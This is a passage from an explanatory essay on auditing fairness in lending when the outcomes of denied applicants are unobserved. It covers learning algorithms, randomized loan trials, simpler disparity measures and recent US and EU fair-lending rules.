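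They also prove a more general result. Suppose that some applicants are worth approving but the old rule denies them all. A new rule can then fit the old rule's loan records as well as any rule could and still perform worse on the whole population than the best available rule, because the records have no outcomes for those applicants and so can't show that denying them is a mistake.

Kilbertus and colleagues simulated a new bank using credit-score data from the study by Hardt and colleagues. The bank draws 10,000 applicants, 80% of them white and 20% Black, and breaks even if 70% of its borrowers repay. It lends to everyone above an initial cut-off, fits a standard model to the results and then uses the model to decide who gets loans. When the initial cut-off was 650 or higher, the final rule was essentially useless, however much data the bank collected. Lower initial cut-offs could lead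 to nearly optimal rules. A lender that starts with a fixed cut-off can therefore sometimes still reach a good rule, because its model may extrapolate correctly to applicants below the cut-off.

Having new applicants arrive over time also helps. *Reinforcement Learning in Credit Scoring and Underwriting* (2022) simulated a learner that always picked the applicants who looked best. It failed to find the right model when it chose one borrower at a time from a fixed pool. It did much better when new applicants kept arriving and it approved several per round, though learners that deliberately experimented still did better.

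Kilbertus and colleagues show that a lender can get as close as it likes to the best rule by using data from any policy that gives every kind of applicant some chance of approval, however small. Approving every hundredth application would be enough, even without a random draw. For lending, they prefer to approve everyone predicted to repay and approve the rest at random, with a probability that starts at 50% just below the cut-off and falls as the score falls.

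An experiment on the COMPAS data tested randomized policies, with release in place of a loan. The randomized policies started slightly behind fixed cut-offs, but after 100 of the 200 rounds their accumulated benefit was higher, including losses from the early experimentation. They also had smaller racial gaps in release rates. Those gaps measure demographic parity, so the experiment doesn't show whether randomizing would narrow a gap in true positive rates. The researchers acknowledge that the COMPAS records probably suffer from selective labels.

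### Staying fair while learning

A lottery doesn't make the lender fair while it runs. In the example, approving the winners raises the true positive rates to 85.6% in group A and 64% in group B, which narrows the gap by only 2.4 points. In *Equal Opportunity in Online Classification with Partial Feedback*, Bechavod, Ligett and colleagues (2020) study how much worse the lender's decisions would be if it had to keep the gap small from the first applicant to the last, seeing outcomes only for the people it approves. They prove their results for equal false positive rates and state that the same holds for false negative rates, which are equal across groups exactly when true positive rates are.

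The difficulty is that at the start the lender knows nothing about who repays, so it can't tell which rules are fair. Their algorithm works as follows:

1. It approves everyone for a while. Both groups then have a true positive rate and a false positive rate of 100%, so the lender is certain to be fair.
2. It uses the outcomes to discard every rule whose gap in those early data is more than slightly above the permitted level.
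3. For the remaining applicants, it chooses among the surviving rules, mostly using those that have made the fewest mistakes but sometimes trying others, and keeps learning from the people it approves.

Bechavod and colleagues measure regret, the number of extra mistakes compared with the best rule that meets the permitted gap. Over T applicants, regret grows roughly in proportion to √T, and the true gap exceeds the permitted one by an amount that shrinks in proportion to 1 / T^(1/4). If we ignore constants and logarithmic factors, which can be large, a lender with a million applicants would make about 1,000 extra mistakes and exceed the permitted gap by about 3 points. Reducing the excess to 1 point would take about 10,000 extra mistakes.

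They also prove that no algorithm can improve on this trade-off in general. They construct two almost identical populations and an accurate rule that is fair in one but unfair in the other. Until the lender has seen enough outcomes to tell the populations apart, it can be sure of staying fair only by approving everyone or denying everyone, and both are costly.

The regret is small by the standards of learning theory, but it counts a wrongly denied applicant the same as a default, while most lenders lose far more on a default. Approving the first 1,000 applicants in the running example would lead to 250 defaults. The guarantee also assumes that the mix of applicants never changes.

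### An algorithm for a changing population

Valdrighi and colleagues allow the population to change over time, since a loan changes a borrower's credit score and so affects who looks creditworthy later. Their algorithm, SELLF, adds two penalties to a standard reinforcement learning method that adjusts a policy in small steps to earn more over time. The first penalty applies when the estimated gap between groups, which is calculated using predictions for denied applicants, exceeds half the tolerance. The second grows as denied applicants become less like the people whom any version of the policy has approved. To keep the second penalty low, the policy has to go on approving some people who are predicted to be risky, which makes the predictions for denied applicants more reliable.

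The test of SELLF used a simulated loan market based on credit-score data. Scores run from 1 to 10, rising by one when a borrower repays and falling by one when a borrower defaults. A repaid loan earns 0.2 and a default loses 0.8. The tolerance for the gap in true positive rates was 5 points. The amounts in the table exclude the 1,000 units of money that each simulated lender starts with.

| Method | Gap in true positive rates, points | Profit |
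|---|---|---|
| **Maximizes profit only** | 38 | 625 |
| **Three fairness methods that use approved applicants only** | 30 to 41 | 627 to 630 |
| **Fairness method that sees every true outcome** | 5 | 157 |
| **SELLF** | 3 | 246 |
| **SELLF, but never approving anyone with less than a 25% chance** | 5 | 326 |

The three ordinary fairness methods did about as badly as the one that ignored fairness, as expected from the zero gap among approved applicants. SELLF met the tolerance without seeing the missing outcomes, but the paper gives its gap as 3 points in the results table and 5 in the discussion. The last row is encouraging for lenders that would refuse to experiment with the riskiest applicants, although its setup breaks an assumption of the theory.

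SELLF lost about 60% of the profit, whereas equal opportunity cost 7% in the case study by Hardt and colleagues. Missing outcomes can't explain the difference, because the method that had access to every outcome earned even less than SELLF. The loss may come from the learning methods or the way the simulation works.

SELLF also did well in simulations of bail and school admission, which used other fairness criteria, but no method got the gap below 12 points in the school simulation. All three simulations assume selection on recorded information. Valdrighi and colleagues note that using a policy on real people while it is still learning may be infeasible where the stakes are high.

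### Lenders that have approved people at random

Monedo's random approvals in Spain most closely match the lottery in the example, but they were expensive because about two thirds of the loans went bad. *Fighting Sampling Bias* also estimates that using a better evaluation of applicants without outcomes to decide how many people to accept would raise profit by about 8%, so knowing more about denied applicants can benefit the lender too.

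A South African lender found that loans to applicants it would have denied could pay for themselves. Karlan and Zinman (2008), in *Expanding Credit Access*, worked with the lender, which charged about 200% a year on four-month loans, typically of about $127. Its managers suspected that branch staff were too strict. Over two months in 2004, loan officers at eight branches approved 1,405 new applicants in the normal way and sorted the other 1,492 into 705 clearly bad risks and 787 marginal ones. Software then randomly selected marginal applicants for the officers to approve, with a probability of 50% for those with better scores and 25% for the rest.

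The officers, whose pay discouraged risk, made the loan in only 53% of these cases, a total of 172 loans. Of those, 71.5% were fully repaid, compared with 76.4% of normal loans. The researchers estimate that the extra loans earned the lender about $32 each, less than normal loans but enough to satisfy the managers.

An auditor could not use this trial as it stands to check equal opportunity, even with records of each applicant's group. The officers chose which of the selected people got a loan, so the 172 borrowers are not a random sample of the marginal applicants. The 705 clearly bad risks had no chance of getting a loan. If the marginal applicants as a whole would have repaid at the 71.5% rate, the lender's normal process could have approved anywhere from 46% of creditworthy applicants (if all of the 705 would have repaid) to 66% (if none would have).

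A Nigerian company that lends through a phone app ran a cleaner experiment. *Instant Loans Can Lift Subjective Well-Being* (Björkegren, Blumenstock and colleagues, 2022) describes a trial with 46,937 new applicants. The company approved half of them regardless of credit score, unless the application raised a fraud alert. First loans were tiny, with limits between about $3 and $36 and interest of 15% to 22% a month. Of the borrowers the researchers followed, 23% defaulted at least once within about three months. The trial measured borrowers' welfare, not fairness, but an audit needs the same design because it gives people at every score a known chance of approval.

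Even this design leaves some outcomes missing, because about 15% of the company's approved applicants never took out a loan. In the running example, if 8 of B's 50 lottery winners declined the offer, the lender would have 42 outcomes, and those 8 might be the ones who had found better terms elsewhere. The lender can bound their outcomes as it would for any denied applicant.

### Is it right to lend by lottery?

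The main objection is that the lender makes loans it expects many people to be unable to repay. In the example, 38 people end up with a debt they can't pay, and perhaps a damaged credit record, so that the lender can measure its fairness. Future applicants benefit most from the audit, but the people approved for the experiment bear the risk. The company in Nigeria also bars anyone who defaults from borrowing again, so some of them may lose access to later loans.

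Another complaint is unequal treatment, because two applicants with identical files who would both have been denied can get different decisions based on a random number. Kilbertus and colleagues consider randomly denying a loan to someone predicted to repay wasteful and open to challenge by the applicant, so their lending version randomizes only below the cut-off. They call releasing defendants by a coin flip unethical and say that criminal justice needs a wider debate about making decisions by chance.

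But the lottery in the example doesn't take a loan away from anyone. It gives every denied applicant a 10% chance instead of no chance, and 42 people who would have repaid get loans. Without it, the 420 creditworthy people the lender denied can't show that it was wrong about them, and neither can similar people who apply next year. According to *Adaptive Bounded Exploration and Intermediate Actions for Data Debiasing*, a lender that never approves anyone below its cut-off can end up with a cut-off that is too high and select too few people from minority groups. So not experimenting also harms people, but the harm doesn't appear in the lender's records.

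Repayment data could also help the lender treat later applicants better. *Resolving the Disparate Impact of Uncertainty* (Reich, 2021) proves that when prediction is imperfect, a group with a lower base rate can match another group's true positive rate only if its share of approvals exceeds its share of the people who would repay, or if the lender's decisions are more accurate for it. Reich recommends collecting more data about that group, and a lottery is one way to do so.

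The lottery benefits its winners on average if a default harms a borrower less than 1.1 times as much as a repaid loan helps one, because 42 of the 80 winners repay and 38 default. That limit is 1.5 for group B but only 0.67 for group A, whose denied applicants are more likely to default. It would be about 0.5 at the repayment rate of Monedo's random borrowers and about 2.5 at that of the extra loans in South Africa.

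The trials give some idea of the benefit. In South Africa, six to twelve months after applying, people whom the software had selected were 11 percentage points more likely to have a job than those it had not selected, and 6 points less likely to report hunger at home. They also reported more stress. Karlan and Zinman found harm to mental health among women but not men, while Innovations for Poverty Action's *Small Consumer Loans for the Working Poor in South Africa* reports more stress and less depression among men and no effect on women. The Nigerian trial found a large improvement in well-being, 0.28 standard deviations, and no large harms, but these results come only from the 1,618 people who completed a phone survey about three months later. Karlan and Zinman's *Expanding Microenterprise Credit Access Using Randomized Supply Decisions to Estimate the Impacts* reports mixed effects from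 a similar trial with small-business owners in Manila.

These results are evidence against the idea that lending to people below the cut-off usually hurts them. But they are averages over everyone selected, so gains for the rest could mask a serious loss for the people who defaulted. All three trials also took place where credit was scarce, and the loans in Nigeria were far smaller than a typical bank loan, so the results provide little evidence about the effect of a $10,000 loan on someone who can already borrow elsewhere.

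Consent is a separate problem. The South African applicants did not know that chance had played a part in the decision. A lender could tell applicants approved by chance that its normal process had turned them down and let them refuse the loan. It could also promise not to pursue them or report them to a credit bureau if they defaulted. That would remove much of the harm, but borrowers who know that a default has no consequences may repay less often than they would under the lender's normal terms. The lender would then count too few creditworthy people among the denied and look fairer than it is. Offering small loans on normal terms and explaining the risk in advance protects these borrowers less but measures repayment more accurately.

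## Measures that do not need the outcomes of denied applicants

Most lenders will never lend by lottery, and regulators, journalists and civil rights groups usually have to judge a lender from its past decisions. They can compare approval rates, decisions on applicants with similar files, or repayment among the people the lender only just approved. These comparisons don't need the missing outcomes because they measure something other than equal opportunity.

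### Approval rates

US lenders usually express a gap in approval rates as a ratio, which they call the adverse impact ratio. In the running example it is 50 / 70, or 71%. The best-known benchmark comes from employment law, in the Uniform Guidelines on Employee Selection Procedures of 1978. Under these guidelines, federal agencies generally regard a selection rate below four fifths (80%) of the highest group's rate as evidence of adverse impact, and the lender's ratio is below that threshold. Many lenders treat a ratio below 80% or 90% as a warning, according to Green's essay *Algorithmic Fairness in Lending*. Green is a data scientist who used to work on the subject at the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB), the federal regulator for consumer lending.

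The ratio changes greatly if the analyst compares denial rates instead of approval rates. A lender that approves 98% of one group and 90% of another has an approval ratio of 92%, which easily passes the four-fifths rule, although it denies the second group five times as often.

Elzayn and colleagues applied the measure to US mortgage applications filed from 2004 to 2023. The difference in denial rates between Black and white applicants was fairly stable until 2016 and then narrowed. In recent years, the ratio of Black to white approval rates has stayed above 80% for the first time. Lenders still denied Black applicants more often than white applicants in every state.

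The approval rate is one of three numbers that determine the true positive rate:

true positive rate = approval rate × repayment rate of borrowers / base rate

The true positive rate is 70% × 90% / 75% = 84% for group A and 50% × 90% / 75% = 60% for group B. Only the base rate, 75% in this example, is unknown. When borrowers in both groups repay equally often and the base rates match, as they do here, the ratio of true positive rates equals the ratio of approval rates. If the base rates differ, the four-fifths ratio can indicate a disadvantage for the group with the higher true positive rate.

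Hardt and colleagues' two objections to demographic parity also apply to the ratio. If 75% of applicants in group A and 55% in group B would repay, a lender that approved exactly those people would have a ratio of 73% and fail. The lender in the example would pass with 60 more approvals in group B, even if all 60 loans went to people who would default.

Someone may prefer to compare approval rates for reasons unrelated to missing data. Green points out that redlining (refusing loans by neighbourhood) and job discrimination have made it harder for some groups to earn, save and keep a good credit record. Approval rates capture the effect of that history on who gets credit, which equal opportunity can't do because it takes each person's ability to repay as given. Critics of approval rates reply that it isn't a credit model's job to correct inequities in society.

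### Applicants with similar files

Auditors often try to separate a lender's treatment of a group from the group's financial position by comparing applicants with similar files. The lender in the example approved 75% of A's high scorers and 67% of B's, and 50% of A's low scorers and 25% of B's. Weighted by the scores of all 2,000 applicants, the gap is about 13 points, compared with 20 points before controlling for score. Even with score as the only control, the gap depends on the weights used. It is 12 points with group A's mix of scores and 15 with group B's.

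With real data there are many more choices. Elzayn and colleagues estimated the difference in denial rates between Black and white mortgage applicants with progressively longer lists of controls:

- loan purpose, loan amount, income and whether there was a co-applicant;
- the same plus credit score, loan term, and the ratios of debt to income and of loan to property value;
- the same plus the recommendation of an automated underwriting system;
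- the same plus the county of the property.

In every version of the model, lenders denied Black applicants more often, but the largest estimate of the gap was more than six times the smallest. The gap tended to shrink as the model included more controls and allowed them to affect the decision more flexibly.

If the racial gap shrinks as controls are added, lenders may be ignoring race and responding to facts that the shorter lists of controls omit, or the added controls may themselves reflect discrimination. The data can't distinguish these explanations. Controlling for county, for instance, could hide the effect of redlining, which is generally illegal.

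Which factors a test should control for depends on the legal claim. Elzayn and colleagues cite the law professor Ian Ayres, who argues that a test for intentional discrimination should control for anything that plausibly affected the decision. In his view, a test for **disparate impact**, meaning unjustified harm to a group from a neutral policy, should control only for factors with a plausible business justification.

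Press and campaign evidence often doesn't need the outcomes of denied applicants. According to a report from the New York attorney general's office, cited in the lawsuit announcement *Trump Administration Sued Over Rollback of Fair Lending Protections* (Rouzer, 2026), as of 2023 lenders denied mortgages to applicants of colour more often than to white applicants, regardless of credit score, income, loan size and other factors. This is good evidence that the listed factors don't account for the whole gap, but it doesn't show how many of the denied applicants would have repaid.

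When software makes the decision, an auditor can run the same file twice and change only the applicant's race, or a name that suggests it. The test works on a scorecard or on a language model acting as an underwriter, and does not require knowing who would repay. A changed decision shows that race itself affects the result. An unchanged decision shows much less, because a group could still lose out through inputs the test holds fixed, such as neighbourhood or type of college. Elzayn and colleagues imitated the test for the whole mortgage market by fitting a model to lenders' decisions and switching each applicant's race in the model. This gave the smallest of their estimates.

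A lender can treat identical files the same way and still fail equal opportunity. In the interview example, approving every high scorer and no low scorer gives both groups the same approval rate at each score, but it approves 87% of creditworthy people in group A and 73% in group B. The lender could satisfy equal opportunity by also approving half of B's low scorers at random, which would raise the number of creditworthy people approved in B to 650 out of 750, the same rate as in A. But in a conditional comparison, the approval rate for B's low scorers would then be 50 percentage points higher than for A's.

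### Repayment among the barely approved

The marginal outcome test comes from economist Gary Becker's 1957 work on discrimination. If a lender requires the same chance of repayment from everyone, the riskiest people it approves in each group should repay equally often. In the interview example, the riskiest low scorers whom the officers approved had a 50% chance of repaying in group A and a 70% chance in group B. The test would reveal this double standard using only the outcomes of loans the lender made.

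Marginal borrowers are hard to identify because loan files don't record how likely officers thought each person was to repay. Under the procedures for federal fair lending examinations, examiners are to pick marginal cases by judgement. Credit scores are also a poor guide, because Black mortgage borrowers default more often than white borrowers with the same score.

Elzayn and colleagues studied cross-applicants, who received one approval and one denial on nearly identical applications and then took out the loan. Among these marginal borrowers, Black and Hispanic borrowers defaulted more often than white borrowers. For Black borrowers, this was true in 28 of the 29 states with enough data. Taken at face value, these results suggest that lenders set a slightly lower approval standard for Black and Hispanic applicants.

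The researchers offer several explanations. Lenders or public programs may be trying to approve more minority borrowers. Lenders may rely on models that ignore race and underestimate the default risk of Black applicants, as the researchers' own models did. Or lenders may care about factors other than default, such as the profit on a loan.

Default rates among applicants approved by one lender and denied by another can also differ by race because lenders differ in strictness, even if both lenders ignore race. If one requires a 90% chance of repayment and the other requires 60%, these applicants could have any chance between those two figures. Suppose the white applicants in that range cluster near 85% and the Black applicants near 65%. The Black applicants will then default more often. The method is meant to avoid inframarginality, the problem of averaging over people far from the cut-off,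 but some of that problem can remain when lenders' cut-offs differ.

The study's measure of representativeness gives a result in the same direction as the marginal test. It ranks all applicants by predicted default risk, selects the safest ones, as many as lenders approved, and compares the racial mix of that group with that of the approved applicants. Black applicants made up a slightly larger share of the approved group than of the safest group. The measure predicts the missing outcomes of denied applicants with a model trained on approved loans, so it relies on the assumption of selection on recorded information.

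### A lender that judges only default risk

The same study therefore has two results that seem to conflict. Creditworthy Black cross-applicants received more denials than creditworthy white ones, while marginal Black borrowers defaulted more. To see which measures a race-neutral lender would satisfy, Elzayn and colleagues imagine one that approves anyone whose expected default risk is below a fixed level, denies anyone above it and decides by coin flip at exactly that level. Their invented example, scaled to 180 people in each group and with a cut-off at a one-third risk of default, looks like this:

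| | First group | Second group | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Certain to repay** | 60 | 30 | Approve |
| **Two-thirds chance of repaying** | 120 | 90 | Coin flip |
| **One-third chance of repaying** | 0 | 60 | Deny |
| **Would repay** | 140 | 110 | |
| **Would repay and approved** | 100 | 60 | |
| **True positive rate** | 71% | 55% | |

The lender passes the marginal outcome test, because two thirds of the people at the cut-off repay in both groups. It fails equal opportunity by 17 points, because it denies 2/7 of the creditworthy people in the first group and 5/11 in the second. In the first group it also approves half of the people who would default, compared with only 21% in the second. The paper gives the 2/7 share as 1/7, an arithmetic error that does not change the conclusion.

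Of the study's measures, only the marginal outcome test would hold in general for such a lender. That test can show that a lender demands more of one group. It can't detect when imperfect prediction leads the lender to deny a larger share of one group's creditworthy applicants, which equal opportunity can show.

Real lenders in the mortgage data behaved differently from this imaginary lender. They failed the marginal outcome test, which the imaginary lender would pass. Among cross-applicants who defaulted, they approved Black and white applicants about equally often, which the imaginary lender generally would not do. The researchers conclude that lenders either were not deciding on default risk alone or were misjudging it.

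An auditor could not safely replace equal opportunity with any of the easier measures that Elzayn and colleagues compared across 40 states. They measured equal opportunity as the racial gap among cross-applicants who repaid. This gap had a correlation of 0.47 with the raw gap in denial rates, 0.21 with the denial gap after controls, and 0.09 with the marginal outcome test. The true relationships may be closer, because some states had as few as five Black cross-applicants in a category, and chance variation in such small samples weakens correlations.

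### What US law asks of lenders

The stated purpose of Regulation B, which implements the Equal Credit Opportunity Act, is "to promote the availability of credit to all creditworthy applicants" without regard to race and other protected traits. Elzayn and colleagues interpret this as close to equal opportunity, if "creditworthy" means that an applicant would not default.

In practice, lenders start with approval rates. Green proposes a scheme for a lender checking its underwriting model:

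1. If the adverse impact ratio for any group is below 80%, the lender searches for a less discriminatory model that narrows the gap in approval rates.
2. If the ratio is between 80% and 90%, it does the same but limits how much the search may worsen the gap in false positive rates.
3. If every ratio is above 90%, it may do nothing, or search for a model with a smaller gap in false positive rates.

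Green counts default as the positive outcome, so equal false positive rates in his scheme are equal opportunity. The lender in the example, with a ratio of 71%, would monitor its equal opportunity gap without necessarily acting on it. Green grants that controlling for actual repayment is easier to defend in principle. He ranks it second partly because lenders have to estimate outcomes for the people they denied, and the errors grow when a lender has denied one group more often. The earlier section on bounds explains when an auditor can prove, without those estimates, that a less discriminatory rule exists.

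The legal reason for such searches has weakened considerably. From 1977, Regulation B included an "effects test", under which a neutral policy could be unlawful because of its effect on a protected group. In April 2025 President Trump signed Executive Order 14281, which makes it federal policy to eliminate disparate-impact liability as far as possible. The order, titled "Restoring Equality of Opportunity and Meritocracy", is unrelated to the statistical criterion of equal opportunity.

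A year later the CFPB's *Equal Credit Opportunity Act (Regulation B)* (2026) removed the effects test, effective July 21, 2026. The amended rule states that the act "does not provide that the 'effects test' applies". Neutral criteria remain unlawful only if they serve as proxies for a protected trait and someone designed or applied them intending to help or harm people because of that trait. According to the law firm Venable's summary, *CFPB Makes Significant Changes to Regulation B* (2026), the agency had already told Congress that it no longer used disparate impact in supervision or enforcement and was looking for direct evidence of intentional discrimination.

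The CFPB bases its argument on the wording of the statute. In 2015 the Supreme Court allowed disparate-impact claims under the Fair Housing Act, emphasizing that act's language about the consequences of an action. The CFPB finds no such language in the Equal Credit Opportunity Act, which forbids discrimination "on the basis of" race and other traits. It also worries that lenders might take race into account to avoid liability. Opponents cite the Senate report on the 1976 version of the act, in which the committee expected courts and agencies to consider the effects of a lender's practices as well as its motives. Most of the roughly 64,500 public comments opposed the change.

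The Supreme Court has not ruled on the question for credit, and the CFPB acknowledges that courts ultimately decide what a statute means. Fair housing groups sued in Washington, D.C., in May 2026, as Casey reported in *Fair housing groups file lawsuit arguing a federal rule change removes protections* (2026). The National Urban League and an association of Massachusetts community developers filed the suit that Rouzer describes in October.

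The CFPB did not change the purpose clause about creditworthy applicants, so Regulation B still aims at fair access for people who would repay. But a federal examiner applying it would no longer treat a large approval gap as a violation in itself. Lenders also can't easily remedy the gap by group, because the new rule bars for-profit lenders from using race, colour, national origin or sex to decide who qualifies for a special purpose credit program. The act otherwise exempts these programs from its ban on discrimination.

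The change matters most for personal loans, credit cards, car loans and some business credit. Consumer Finance Monitor's *CFPB's final rule recalibrates fair lending enforcement* (2026) explains that home loans also fall under the Fair Housing Act, so mortgage lenders still risk disparate-impact claims. In January 2026, the Department of Housing and Urban Development (HUD, 2026) proposed removing its own disparate-impact regulations under that act. The Supreme Court's reading of the statute would still stand, but plaintiffs and lenders would lose the agency's rules for proving or defending a claim.

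### State rules and the EU AI Act

State law can still apply to what federal supervisors now ignore. On September 17, 2026, fourteen state attorneys general issued guidance that covers lending and affirms that they will keep enforcing civil rights protections, according to the National Fair Housing Alliance statement *NFHA Commends State Attorneys General for Affirming Key Antidiscrimination Protections* (Smith, 2026).

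New Jersey's disparate-impact rules took effect in late 2025. The Mortgage Bankers Association has sued to block them, and its lawyers call them the most expansive in the country (Lee, 2026, *MBA files lawsuit to halt New Jersey's disparate-impact rules*). The association argues that the rules push lenders towards race-conscious choices that federal law forbids (Romero, 2026, *Mortgage Bankers Association sues to block New Jersey's new disparate-impact rule*).

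The objection is strong against the correction by Hardt and colleagues, which needs a separate cut-off for each group. It is weaker against a search among models that don't use race, where the lender uses race to compare the candidate models but not to decide on applications.

The European Union's AI Act of 2024 regulates the data and the process without setting a fairness threshold. It classes AI systems that assess people's creditworthiness as high-risk, except those that detect fraud. Developers must use data that is sufficiently representative of the people the system will assess, check it for biases that could lead to unlawful discrimination, and identify gaps in it. A file containing only approved applicants is hard to reconcile with these requirements. The act also allows developers, under strict conditions, to process sensitive data such as ethnic origin to detect bias. A lender must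 assess the system's effects on fundamental rights before first using it.

None of these duties includes equal opportunity or any other criterion by name. The act originally set August 2, 2026 as their start date. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing them to December 2027 at the latest, so a lender's deadline depends on whether that proposal became law.

### Which loan would the applicant have repaid?

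Another advantage of the measures that use only decisions is that an approval or a denial is a definite event. Equal opportunity relies on the claim that 300 of group B's denied applicants would have repaid, which is incomplete until someone specifies the loan they would have repaid.

Suppose 300 applicants would repay $10,000 over three years at 12% interest, the terms that approved applicants got. At 25%, perhaps only 240 would, and the number in group A might fall from 120 to 100. The true positive rates would then be 86% and 65%, a gap of 21 points instead of 24. For a loan of $5,000 at 12%, perhaps 350 and 140 would repay, and the gap would be nearly 26 points. The lender's decisions are the same in all three cases.

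Assuming harsher loan terms for denied applicants makes the lender look fairer, because some wrongful denials then count as correct. If the lender sets its price by risk and the auditor assumes the price it would have charged denied applicants, the lender's low opinion of them raises that price, which raises their chance of default. If the lender would have charged 25% only to group B, the measured gap falls to 19 points, so unfair pricing would hide part of the unfairness in approvals. An auditor can avoid this by assuming the same terms for both groups, such as the amount each person requested at the price approved applicants paid.

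Elzayn and colleagues do not study pricing, help during the application, or discouragement before it, but the Equal Credit Opportunity Act forbids discrimination in "any aspect of a credit transaction". A lender that approved everyone but charged group B twice as much interest would satisfy equal opportunity, equalized odds, the four-fifths ratio and any comparison of approvals among similar files. Some people in group B would default because of the higher interest, and the lender's records would then show group B as the worse risk.

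A denied applicant's outcome is as well defined as any other potential outcome once the auditor specifies the loan's amount, price and repayment period. If a lottery offered denied applicants exactly that loan, the auditor could observe the outcome for the winners.
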